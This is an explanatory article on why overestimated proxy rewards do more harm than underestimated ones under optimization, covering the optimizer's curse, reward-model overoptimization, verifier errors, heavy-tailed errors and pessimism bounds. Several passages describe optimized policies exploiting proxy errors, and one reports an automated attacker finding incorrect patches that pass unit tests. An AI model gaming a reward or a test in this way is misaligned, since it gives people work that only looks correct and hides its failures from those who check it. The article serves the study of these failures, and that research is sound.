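# Overestimated and underestimated reward: why the direction of an error matters under optimization

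## What does it mean for a reward to be overestimated or underestimated?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores how good an outcome is. Developers use rewards to train language models and other AI systems, and to choose among the outputs of trained systems. In both cases, an algorithm called the optimizer searches for whatever earns the highest reward. The reward rarely matches what the developers want, so some outputs score higher than they deserve and others lower. Researchers in decision analysis, reinforcement learning and AI safety have argued that the direction of the error matters a great deal, because an optimizer seeks out high scores and passes over low ones.

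### Error, regret and disappointment

The true reward of an outcome is its actual value to the designer. Some researchers call this the "gold" or "ground truth" reward. The proxy reward is the score the optimizer uses instead. The error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, so a positive error is an overestimate and a negative error is an underestimate. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) defines the two terms the same way.

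Suppose a language model has drafted five answers to one question. In practice, nobody could confidently fill in the second column of this table.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| E | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An optimizer that picks the answer with the highest proxy reward returns D. Regret is the true reward of the best available option minus the true reward of the chosen one, here 8 − 2 = 6. Disappointment is the chosen option's proxy reward minus its true reward, here 9 − 2 = 7. The term comes from decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) uses it for the shortfall people can expect when they choose by estimated value.

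Regret and disappointment often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the proxy had scored D correctly at 2 and overestimated A at 10, the optimizer would have picked A, with a disappointment of 2 and no regret. If it had scored D correctly but underestimated A at 3, the optimizer would have picked C, which had the top score of 5. C is worth exactly 5, so there would be no disappointment, but the regret would be 3. An underestimate can therefore leave the user with a worse answer without anything in that answer revealing the error.

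The sign of an error is meaningful only when the proxy and the true reward are on the same scale, and many proxies have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every proxy score in the table would make every error positive, but the optimizer would still pick D. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) rescales each set of scores and shifts it so that the model's average reward before optimization is zero. The sign convention also varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) subtracts the proxy from the true reward, so an overestimate has a negative error.

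### Why developers use proxies

Nobody has a formula for the true reward of a chatbot's answer. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the field has no universally good reward function for chatbots. Developers therefore learn a reward function from people's choices, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the prompt asks about the president of South Africa. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The person preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, to many thousands of such choices. Under the standard assumption, known as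 the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference d between their rewards and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Because only differences enter the formula, the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies.

The fitted model can score answers that no one has compared, and some of those scores are wrong. Lambert gives two examples, both overestimates: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare fragments of text that raise the score when a model repeats them.

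In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the output and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer checker compares the final answer with an answer key, a unit test runs the submitted code and checks the result, and in some systems a second language model acts as judge. Verifiers are also proxies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and that no set of unit tests is complete.

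The sign of a verifier's error is easy to determine when the true reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. If the verifier accepts an incorrect output, the error is +1, an overestimate called a false positive. If it rejects a correct output, the error is −1, an underestimate called a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a faulty verifier using only these two rates.

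Different checks tend to err in different directions. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rule-based answer checkers mostly reject correct answers. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, one such checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that passed the tests.

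Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a true positive if the designer cares only about the answer, and a false positive if the designer cares about the reasoning.

### Three optimizers and their strength

The simplest optimizer picks the option with the highest estimated value from a list, as a firm does when it estimates the profit of each proposed project and funds the top one. A longer list makes the search stronger.

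Best-of-N applies the same rule to a list that a language model produces on request. The model draws N answers to a prompt, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The model does not change. N is the obvious measure of optimization strength, but researchers often convert it into a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one policy has moved from another. A policy is the rule that gives each possible output a probability. The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely produced. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues calculate it with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for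 N = 60,000, the largest number they tried.

Policy gradient methods change the model itself over many training cycles. In each cycle, the model samples several answers to a prompt and the proxy scores them. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage, then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a verifier gives two of eight answers a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the average is 0.25, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.25. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used variant, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The next cycle samples from the adjusted model, so later samples reflect earlier rewards. Researchers measure the strength of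 this optimization by the number of training steps or by the KL divergence from the starting model.

Developers often add a KL penalty, so training maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give the best policy under this objective, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(proxy reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller β allows a stronger search. If one answer scores two points more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5.

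To study how stronger optimization affects the true reward, experimenters need a way to measure that reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. As they optimized against a proxy, the larger model's score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. Overoptimization is the later stage, in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has improved at earning the proxy reward, which is a different task from the intended one.

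The same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization for every method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N did, both to optimize and to overoptimize, and advised against using it to compare methods. Researchers also disagree about what the KL penalty does. In the 2022 experiments, the true reward at a given KL distance was the same whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though the experimenters warned that this could be due to their particular settings. Lambert, by contrast, holds that a larger penalty reduces overoptimization even at the same KL distance.

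### The claim and its conditions

The strong form of the claim is that optimization amplifies overestimates, while most underestimates are harmless. *Goodhart's Curse*, a LessWrong article about a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues for the first half. It says that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value, even without intending to exploit mistakes. Buckman and colleagues assert both halves. They say that a single large overestimate among the options can lead to significant regret, whereas underestimates matter little as long as at least one good option is scored roughly correctly. In the table above, the error on D decides the outcome, and the errors on B and E don't affect it.

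*Goodhart's Curse* also says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the effect. The usual arguments seem to need at least four conditions.

A proxy's errors do harm only when optimization is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on which outputs the errors affect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates what happens when a proxy ranks the very best responses in reverse order. The results look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapse as it grows. In a small worked model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), two proxies have the same largest error, 0.9. One overrates poor outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Optimization first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, and further optimization then lowers it to 0.40. The other makes its largest overestimate on an output that is already common, and the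 true reward falls from the start.

There also have to be many options, because each one is another chance for a large overestimate. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, the problem grows with the size of the space the optimizer searches, whether it lists the options one by one or moves through them by gradient steps.

The errors matter only if they are isolated, meaning they affect some options but not the competing ones. A proxy that scored all five answers in the table three points too high would overestimate every answer but still rank them correctly. More generally, any part of the error that the options share cancels out when the optimizer compares them.

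Finally, the error must go uncorrected. An agent that can keep experimenting may try an overestimated option, find out what it is worth and lower the estimate. Buckman and colleagues contrast exploration, where optimism is a well-known principle, with choosing based on a fixed dataset, where they recommend pessimism. Training against a verifier resembles the fixed case because, although the model produces fresh answers at every step, the same verifier scores them, with the same faults. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that what developers can observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Their remedy relies on separate audits of correctness.

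## Why does picking the highest score favour overestimated options?

Suppose a firm must choose among three projects that are all worth exactly 0. Its analysts' estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The firm funds the project with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the project falls short of it by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse. It occurs because picking the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high.

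Since the projects are equally valuable, error alone decides which one scores highest. The winner is underestimated only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. With ten options, it happens about one time in a thousand. The expected top score also rises with the number of options, to about 1.54 for 10 worthless options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The curse also applies when the options differ in value. The score of the truly best option is right on average, and the winning score is always at least as high as that score. The average winning score is therefore at least as high as the best option's true value. This means the expected disappointment is at least as large as the expected regret, which is never negative because the winner can't be worth more than the best option.

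Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because errors are then less likely to change which option is picked. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected simulation results for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper reported 0.22). When the spacing is three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

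Others had noticed the effect earlier in particular settings. Smith and Winkler cite a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on oil-lease auctions, where the most optimistic bidder tends to win and overpay (the "winner's curse"), and a 1974 note by Brown on revenue estimates for investment projects.

### What the winner is still worth

In the first example the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because every project is worth the same. For an example with both, suppose 100 options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their scores include independent errors drawn from the same distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2, and the highest averages about 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the winner is worth about 1.77.

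A random pick would be worth 0 on average, so selecting by score is still a large improvement. The best of the 100 options is worth about 2.51, which leaves a regret of 0.73. The same calculation for shorter and longer lists gives these averages:

| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
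| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

Disappointment and regret both grow with the number of options. The winner's true value grows too, so searching a longer list still helps, but in this example the true value rises only half as much as the score. Positive and negative errors are equally common among the 100 options, but the winner is overestimated about 99% of the time.

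### Shrinking scores towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The decision maker starts with a prior, a distribution of the true values that seem plausible before any scores arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with each score to give a posterior distribution, and the decision maker ranks the options by the means of their posteriors. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the calculation is short:

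posterior mean = prior mean + w × (score − prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

A noisier score has a smaller w, so it moves further towards the prior mean. In the 100-option example w is 1/2, and the winner's 3.55 shrinks to 1.77, which is what the winner is worth on average. The disappointment disappears, but the regret doesn't change, because halving every score leaves the same option with the highest score.

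Shrinkage can improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. One option scores 2 with an error variance of 3, so w is 1/4 and the posterior mean is 0.5. Another scores 1 with an error variance of 0.25, so w is 0.8 and the posterior mean is 0.8. The second option now ranks first despite its lower raw score.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, provided the posterior means are correct, because they already account for all the information that determines the choice. Given a set of scores, an option's posterior mean is its average true value across all cases that produce those scores. The scores also determine which option is chosen, so learning that an option was chosen adds no information, and its average true value still equals its posterior mean. For the same reason, no other way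 of choosing from those scores gives a higher expected true value.

These results depend on the prior. If the decision maker in the 100-option example assumes that true values have a variance of 3 when it is really 1, w is 3/4, the winning score shrinks to 2.66, and the winner still turns out 0.89 worse than expected. If the assumed variance is 1/3, w is 1/4 and the winner turns out 0.89 better than expected. Neither mistake changes which option wins, because all the errors have the same variance. In the two-option example, a wrong prior can change the choice. An assumed variance of 4 gives posterior means of 1.14 and 0.94, so the noisy option wins again, and the expected true value of the choice falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

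Estimating the prior partly from the scores can reduce the guesswork. Smith and Winkler do this with a hierarchical model, which treats the options as members of a common population. Some evidence suggests that shrinkage can work even with a poor model. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports simulations and real-world tests at Meta in which a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions.

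### When errors have heavy tails

In the 100-option example, half of the winning score was real value because both distributions were normal with equal variance. If an option scores 10, a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about e^25 times as likely as a true value of 0 plus an error of 10, because the normal density falls so steeply at extreme values. In this case, a very high score is good evidence of a high true value.

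Heavy-tailed errors reverse this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, an extreme score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a moderate error plus a good option. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an optimizer that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. They prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to that of a random pick. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

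The result for light-tailed errors is much more favourable. Suppose the errors are independent of the true reward, their tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the average true reward of the accepted options rises without limit as the threshold for acceptance rises.

Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty doesn't prevent the catastrophic outcome. Suppose the chance that an output's score exceeds x is x^(−3), which is a heavy tail. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−x),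 a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 at either frequency. So with heavy tails a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the starting model, and its true reward stays almost the same too. The proof shows that such policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on how it proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues think a simple KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow.

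Many true rewards have a maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how the average true reward under best-of-N changes as N grows, if the true reward has a maximum and the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the average climbs to the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off between the starting average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the starting average, so there is a best N beyond which more samples lower the average true reward.

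A proxy that correlates more closely with the true reward delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and true reward, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

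### When errors depend on the true reward

Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward can cancel the whole benefit of selection, but in the limit the optimizer does no worse than picking at random. Errors that depend on the true reward can do more damage, even if they are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy adds normal errors with variance 4 to options worth between −1 and 1, and scores every other option exactly. Its errors average zero at every level of true reward. Even so, roughly one option in 800 scores above 6, while only one in a billion is worth that much, so almost all the options scoring above 6 are worth between −1 and 1. The paper says the average true reward of the selected options approaches 0 as the required score rises. A direct calculation suggests it approaches 1, because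 the options worth 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high score. In either case, selecting for higher scores no longer increases true reward without limit.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for rewards with a minimum and a maximum. If errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true reward, then as N grows, best-of-N converges on the level of true reward where the spread is widest. This happens because, at an extreme score, a difference in spread matters far more than a difference in true reward. When the proxy is noisiest on poor outputs, best-of-N with a large enough N therefore does worse than picking an output at random.

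For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the damage begins. Suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normal, that correct answers have the higher mean, and that incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation. At small N the means dominate and accuracy improves. At large N the spreads dominate and accuracy falls towards zero. The top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

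N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the formula gives an N of about 7. Raising the difference in means to 2 raises N to about 3,000. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore move the problem well beyond the number of samples a developer would draw. The formula only approximates the crossover and doesn't give the exact N with the highest accuracy.

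Dependence between the true reward and the error is not always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a case where the two are correlated and jointly normal. The true reward keeps rising in proportion to the score threshold as long as its variance is larger than the error's. Their second case combines dependence with heavy tails. The largest errors then tend to fall on the least valuable options, and optimization drives the true reward down to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the true reward has no minimum and the error's tail is heaviest for the worst options. The expected true reward then falls without limit.

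### What the tails of real reward models look like

In the theory, the shape of the errors is decisive, but researchers can rarely observe the errors directly. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores instead, reasoning that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only text that earned modest rewards and that the chatbot would almost never produce.

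These findings don't explain why Gao and colleagues had seen the true reward fall under strong optimization, since independent light-tailed errors should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true reward. A policy optimized to produce high errors may also produce features that people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in open models, or that the models in the earlier experiments might have had them.

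Later work has mostly supported the finding of light tails on ordinary inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. To study heavy tails, they therefore had to create them, by raising a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign. This stretches the extremes without changing which of two answers scores higher. They then trained a small language model against this proxy and used a stronger reward model's score to stand in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, that score first rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable under a penalty that weighs large increases in the probability of particular outputs more heavily. The stretching would have made no difference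 to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

Gui and colleagues measured the outcome of selection directly, using answers already marked as correct or incorrect. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, a larger N rarely reduced accuracy, and did so only on tasks that involved writing code. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of four reward models when they were given both the question and the answer. When they were given only the answer, accuracy declined with one model, from a peak at N = 4 to about 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

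The 65 combinations used only 32 answers per prompt, which can be too few to reveal errors that occur only at the very highest scores. If a reward model is wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, best-of-32 will pick an answer from that range about 3% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

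## How much can an error in each direction cost?

A short equation divides regret into a part due to underestimation, a part due to overestimation and a remainder that is never positive. Let r(x) be the true reward of option x and p(x) its proxy reward. The best option has the highest true reward, and the chosen option has the highest proxy reward. Then

r(best) − r(chosen) = [r(best) − p(best)] + [p(best) − p(chosen)] + [p(chosen) − r(chosen)].

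The proxy rewards on the right cancel, so the equation holds for any proxy. The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best option. The second is zero or negative, because no option has a higher proxy reward than the chosen one. The third, the disappointment, is the amount by which the proxy overestimates the chosen option.

In the earlier table of five answers, the best answer (A) was worth 8 and scored 8, while the chosen answer (D) was worth 2 and scored 9. The regret of 6 is therefore 0 − 1 + 7, and it is entirely due to overestimating D. In the variant where the proxy scored D correctly but gave A a 3, the optimizer chose C, which was worth 5 and scored 5. The regret of 3 is then 5 − 2 + 0, and it is entirely due to underestimating A.

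A point of error in either bracket of the equation adds at most a point of regret, but the two directions differ in which options an error can do harm on. A lone underestimate matters only if it falls on the option with the highest true reward, while a lone overestimate can matter on any other option if it is large enough to give that option the highest score, because the optimizer chooses by score.

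The same division works for tasks with a sequence of decisions. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove an exact version for algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset and estimate the value of each action at each step. The chosen policy's loss relative to the best policy comes from overestimates on the steps it takes and underestimates on the steps the best policy would take. Jin and colleagues also prove that deliberately low estimates can eliminate the loss from overestimates, but that no algorithm can eliminate the loss from underestimates if the data contain too little information about the best policy.

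Algorithms that can keep experimenting often add a bonus to their estimates for rarely tried actions, to encourage exploration. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) bounds the regret of such algorithms by the sum of two terms. The term for underestimating the best achievable value grows as the bonus shrinks, and the term for overestimating grows with the bonus, so the lowest regret requires balancing the two.

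Some proofs start from a similar division and then discard the direction of the errors. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), for example, bounds the parts by the largest absolute errors on any policy. The simplest bound of this kind is twice the largest absolute error, which is 14 for the five answers. The bound would still be 14 if the proxy had scored D seven points too low, although the optimizer would then have picked A, with no regret.

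### A bound for any proxy

Nobody knows in advance which option the optimizer will choose, so a guarantee has to allow for an overestimate on any of them. Buckman and colleagues prove such a guarantee as their Theorem 1. For any set of options and any proxy,

regret ≤ inf over x of ( [r(best) − r(x)] + [r(x) − p(x)] ) + sup over x of [p(x) − r(x)].

On a finite list, the infimum (inf) is the smallest value that any option gives, and the supremum (sup) is the largest.

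The infimum term is the smallest sum, across all options, of how much worse an option is than the best one and how far the proxy underestimates it. One nearly optimal option with a roughly correct score is enough to make this term small, however badly the proxy underestimates the others. The supremum term is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the proxy overestimates no option by much.

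For the five answers, the totals in the infimum term are 0 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C, −1 for D and 8 for E. The smallest total is −1 and the largest overestimate is 7, so the bound is 6, which equals the regret. The two r(x) terms cancel in each total, so the infimum is the best true reward minus the highest score, here 8 − 9. The theorem therefore differs from the exact equation only in replacing the overestimate on the chosen option with the largest overestimate on any option, and the bound exceeds the regret by the difference between those two overestimates.

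Buckman and colleagues also show that the bound is tight. This means that the two sides are equal in at least one case, so multiplying the right-hand side by any number below 1 would make the theorem false. Their example has two options, worth 0 and 1, and a proxy that scores both at 1. If the optimizer breaks the tie in favour of the worthless option, the regret is 1 and so is the bound. (The published proof breaks the tie the other way, which would give a regret of 0.)

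Even a tight bound can be far above the regret in a particular case. Suppose the proxy scores every answer in the table correctly except E, which is worth 1 and scores 7. Answer A still has the highest score, 8, so the regret is 0, but the bound is 6. The theorem gives the largest regret that an overestimate of that size could cause, and many large overestimates cause none because another option still scores higher.

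### A single error among many options

Suppose N options have true rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the proxy scores all of them correctly except one, picked at random. If the proxy overestimates that option enough to rank it first, the optimizer chooses it. Its true reward is 1/2 on average and the best option's is 1, so the average regret is 1/2.

If the proxy instead underestimates the option by enough to rank it last, the optimizer's choice changes only if that option was the best, which has probability 1/N. The optimizer then takes the runner-up, which is worth 1/(N − 1) less, so the average regret is 1/(N(N − 1)).

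With five options, the average loss is 0.5 from an overestimate and 0.05 from an underestimate. With 101 options, the figures are 0.5 and about 0.0001. A longer list reduces the loss from an underestimate because the error is less likely to fall on the best option and the runner-up is closer in value to the best. The loss from an overestimate stays the same because a random option is worth 1/2 on average, whatever the length of the list.

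Christiano (2020), in *Hedonic asymmetries*, reaches a similar conclusion about the rewards that evolved in animals. He argues that pessimistic errors are manageable but optimistic ones are catastrophic, because an animal will pursue a reward that corresponds to nothing good. On his account, boredom and an aversion to meaningless pleasures evolved as defences against optimistic errors.

The calculation makes overestimates look worse than they would if both errors were the same size, because only a very large error can lift a poor option to the top. Suppose there are 101 options and the error is exactly 0.2 in either direction. An overestimate then changes the choice only if it falls on an option worth more than 0.8, so the average loss from an overestimate drops to about 0.019. The average loss from an underestimate is still about 0.0001, so the ratio falls from 5,050 to 190.

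An error of 0.015 is only large enough to swap neighbouring options, so it causes the same loss in either direction. Overestimating the runner-up and underestimating the best option both lead to choosing the runner-up. Overestimates cause a greater loss only when they are large enough to lift an option above several better ones.

Underestimates can also be numerous without costing much, provided they fall at random. If the proxy puts k random options at the bottom, the optimizer takes the best of the rest, and the average regret is k/((N − k + 1)(N − 1)). For 101 options this gives:

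| Options underestimated | Average regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.01 |
| 90 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.5 |

Even if the proxy underestimates half the options and ranks them at the bottom, the best of the other half is nearly as good as the best overall. The regret reaches 1/2 only when the proxy underestimates every option but one, because the remaining option is then a random one.

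### Direction is relative

The hundred underestimates in the last row of that table have the same effect as a single overestimate. An optimizer that picks the top score only compares scores, so raising one option by seven points leads to the same choice, and the same regret, as lowering all the others by seven.

Adding a constant to every score changes neither the bound in Theorem 1 nor the choice. If the constant is 10, the infimum falls by 10 and the supremum rises by 10, so the two changes cancel. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting a large constant from every estimate achieves nothing for the same reason.

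The asymmetry therefore concerns isolated errors, measured relative to the errors on the competing options. If a reward model scores every answer three points too high, except for one that it scores ten points too high, the harmful error is the extra seven points on that answer. If it scores every answer ten points too high, except for one that it scores three points too high, that answer is in effect seven points too low, which does harm only if it is the best answer.

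### When the good options share an error

The calculations so far placed the errors at random, but underestimates cause much more regret if they are concentrated on the good options. If the proxy puts 20 random options out of 101 at the bottom, the average regret is about 0.002, whereas if it puts the 20 best options there, the regret is 0.2. The infimum term in Theorem 1 is large in the second case because no good option has a roughly correct score.

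A shared cause can easily make a checker reject every correct answer to a question. This happens if the model writes all its answers as decimals and the checker compares them as strings with a key written as a fraction. Drawing more answers won't help, since they will be decimals too.

A second difficult case is a list where one option is far better than the rest. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 100 are worth 0. A random underestimate that puts an option last now causes a regret of about 0.01 on average, a hundred times as much as with evenly spaced values, because there is no good runner-up. A random overestimate that puts an option on top causes an average regret of about 0.99, which is still 100 times as much. But this difference arises only because the underestimate is unlikely to fall on the good option. If it does, the regret is 1, as large as any overestimate could cause.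 A reward model might well underestimate the good option if it looks unlike anything in the model's training data.

In the third case, every option has an error, and positive and negative errors are equally common. In the earlier example with 100 options and normally distributed values and errors, the three brackets of the equation average 0, −1.04 and 1.77, which add up to the regret of 0.73. Removing one kind of error at a time shows that the overestimates cause most of this regret, even though the underestimates are just as large. If the proxy made only the positive errors and scored the other options correctly, the regret would still be about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 if it made only the negative errors.

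This result depends on the errors having different sizes. If a coin flip decides whether the proxy scores each of the 101 evenly spaced options 2 points too high or 2 points too low, the optimizer picks the best of the options scored too high. On average, that option is one place below the best overall, so the disappointment is 2 but the regret is about 0.01. Removing all the overestimates, or all the underestimates, would leave the choice unchanged. With normally distributed errors, a few overestimates are much larger than the rest, and these let poor options score highest.

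### How close real tasks come to the worst case

Theorem 1 covers the worst possible case. Real proxies might be much better, but Buckman and colleagues argue that algorithms that take their estimates at face value will usually come close to the worst case on real tasks. They reason that most tasks have an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and only a few good ones, and that because data are expensive, the estimates for most policies are very uncertain. With so many uncertain estimates, several are likely to be much too high. The algorithm picks one of these overestimated policies, which is probably bad because good policies are rare.

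They illustrate this with a choice among 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 99% and otherwise gives nothing, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. Each of the other 999 gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1%, and the dataset contains one trial of each. About ten of these bad actions will have given a reward on their only trial, so their average reward in the data is 1, higher than the good action's. The chance that none did is about 4 in 100,000. Picking the action with the highest average therefore almost always lowers expected reward by 0.98, although every estimate is unbiased and nearly all the bad actions are slightly underestimated.

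The premises fit some searches better than others. Bad options vastly outnumber good ones among all possible policies or texts, but best-of-N considers only answers that a trained model produces, and many of those may be good. The argument also assumes many independent chances for a large overestimate. A reward model tends to give similar scores to similar answers, so its errors are partly shared, and a thousand answers provide far fewer than a thousand independent errors. A fault that affects a whole class of bad answers could still do great harm, but the number of answers alone doesn't show that such a fault exists.

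The evidence is mixed. Buckman and colleagues note that researchers have widely observed overestimation on reinforcement learning benchmarks, usually alongside poor performance. In Atari experiments they describe, algorithms that took their estimates at face value did well with an extremely large and varied dataset but collapsed with smaller or less varied ones. In Gui and colleagues' tests of best-of-32, drawing more answers rarely reduced accuracy, a result far from the worst case.

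There is also a theoretical objection to using the worst case to decide which error does more harm. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study how to choose among options using a fixed dataset that contains more observations of some options than others. Their algorithms rank each option by its average observed reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations of that option. A negative α lowers the scores of rarely observed options the most, and a positive α raises them the most. Across a wide range of negative and positive α, the worst-case regret is the same up to a logarithmic factor. A negative α does badly if the good options are among the rarely observed ones, and a positive α does badly if the bad options are.

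Low scores have the advantage of working better in more cases. Suppose the data cover m randomly selected options thoroughly and contain one observation of each of the others. Xiao and colleagues prove that low scoring then has a smaller upper bound on regret than high scoring, unless the m well-covered options are exactly the m worst. With k options, the probability of this exception is at most 1/k. It is 1 in 252 when five of ten options are well covered, but 1 in 2 when one of two is.

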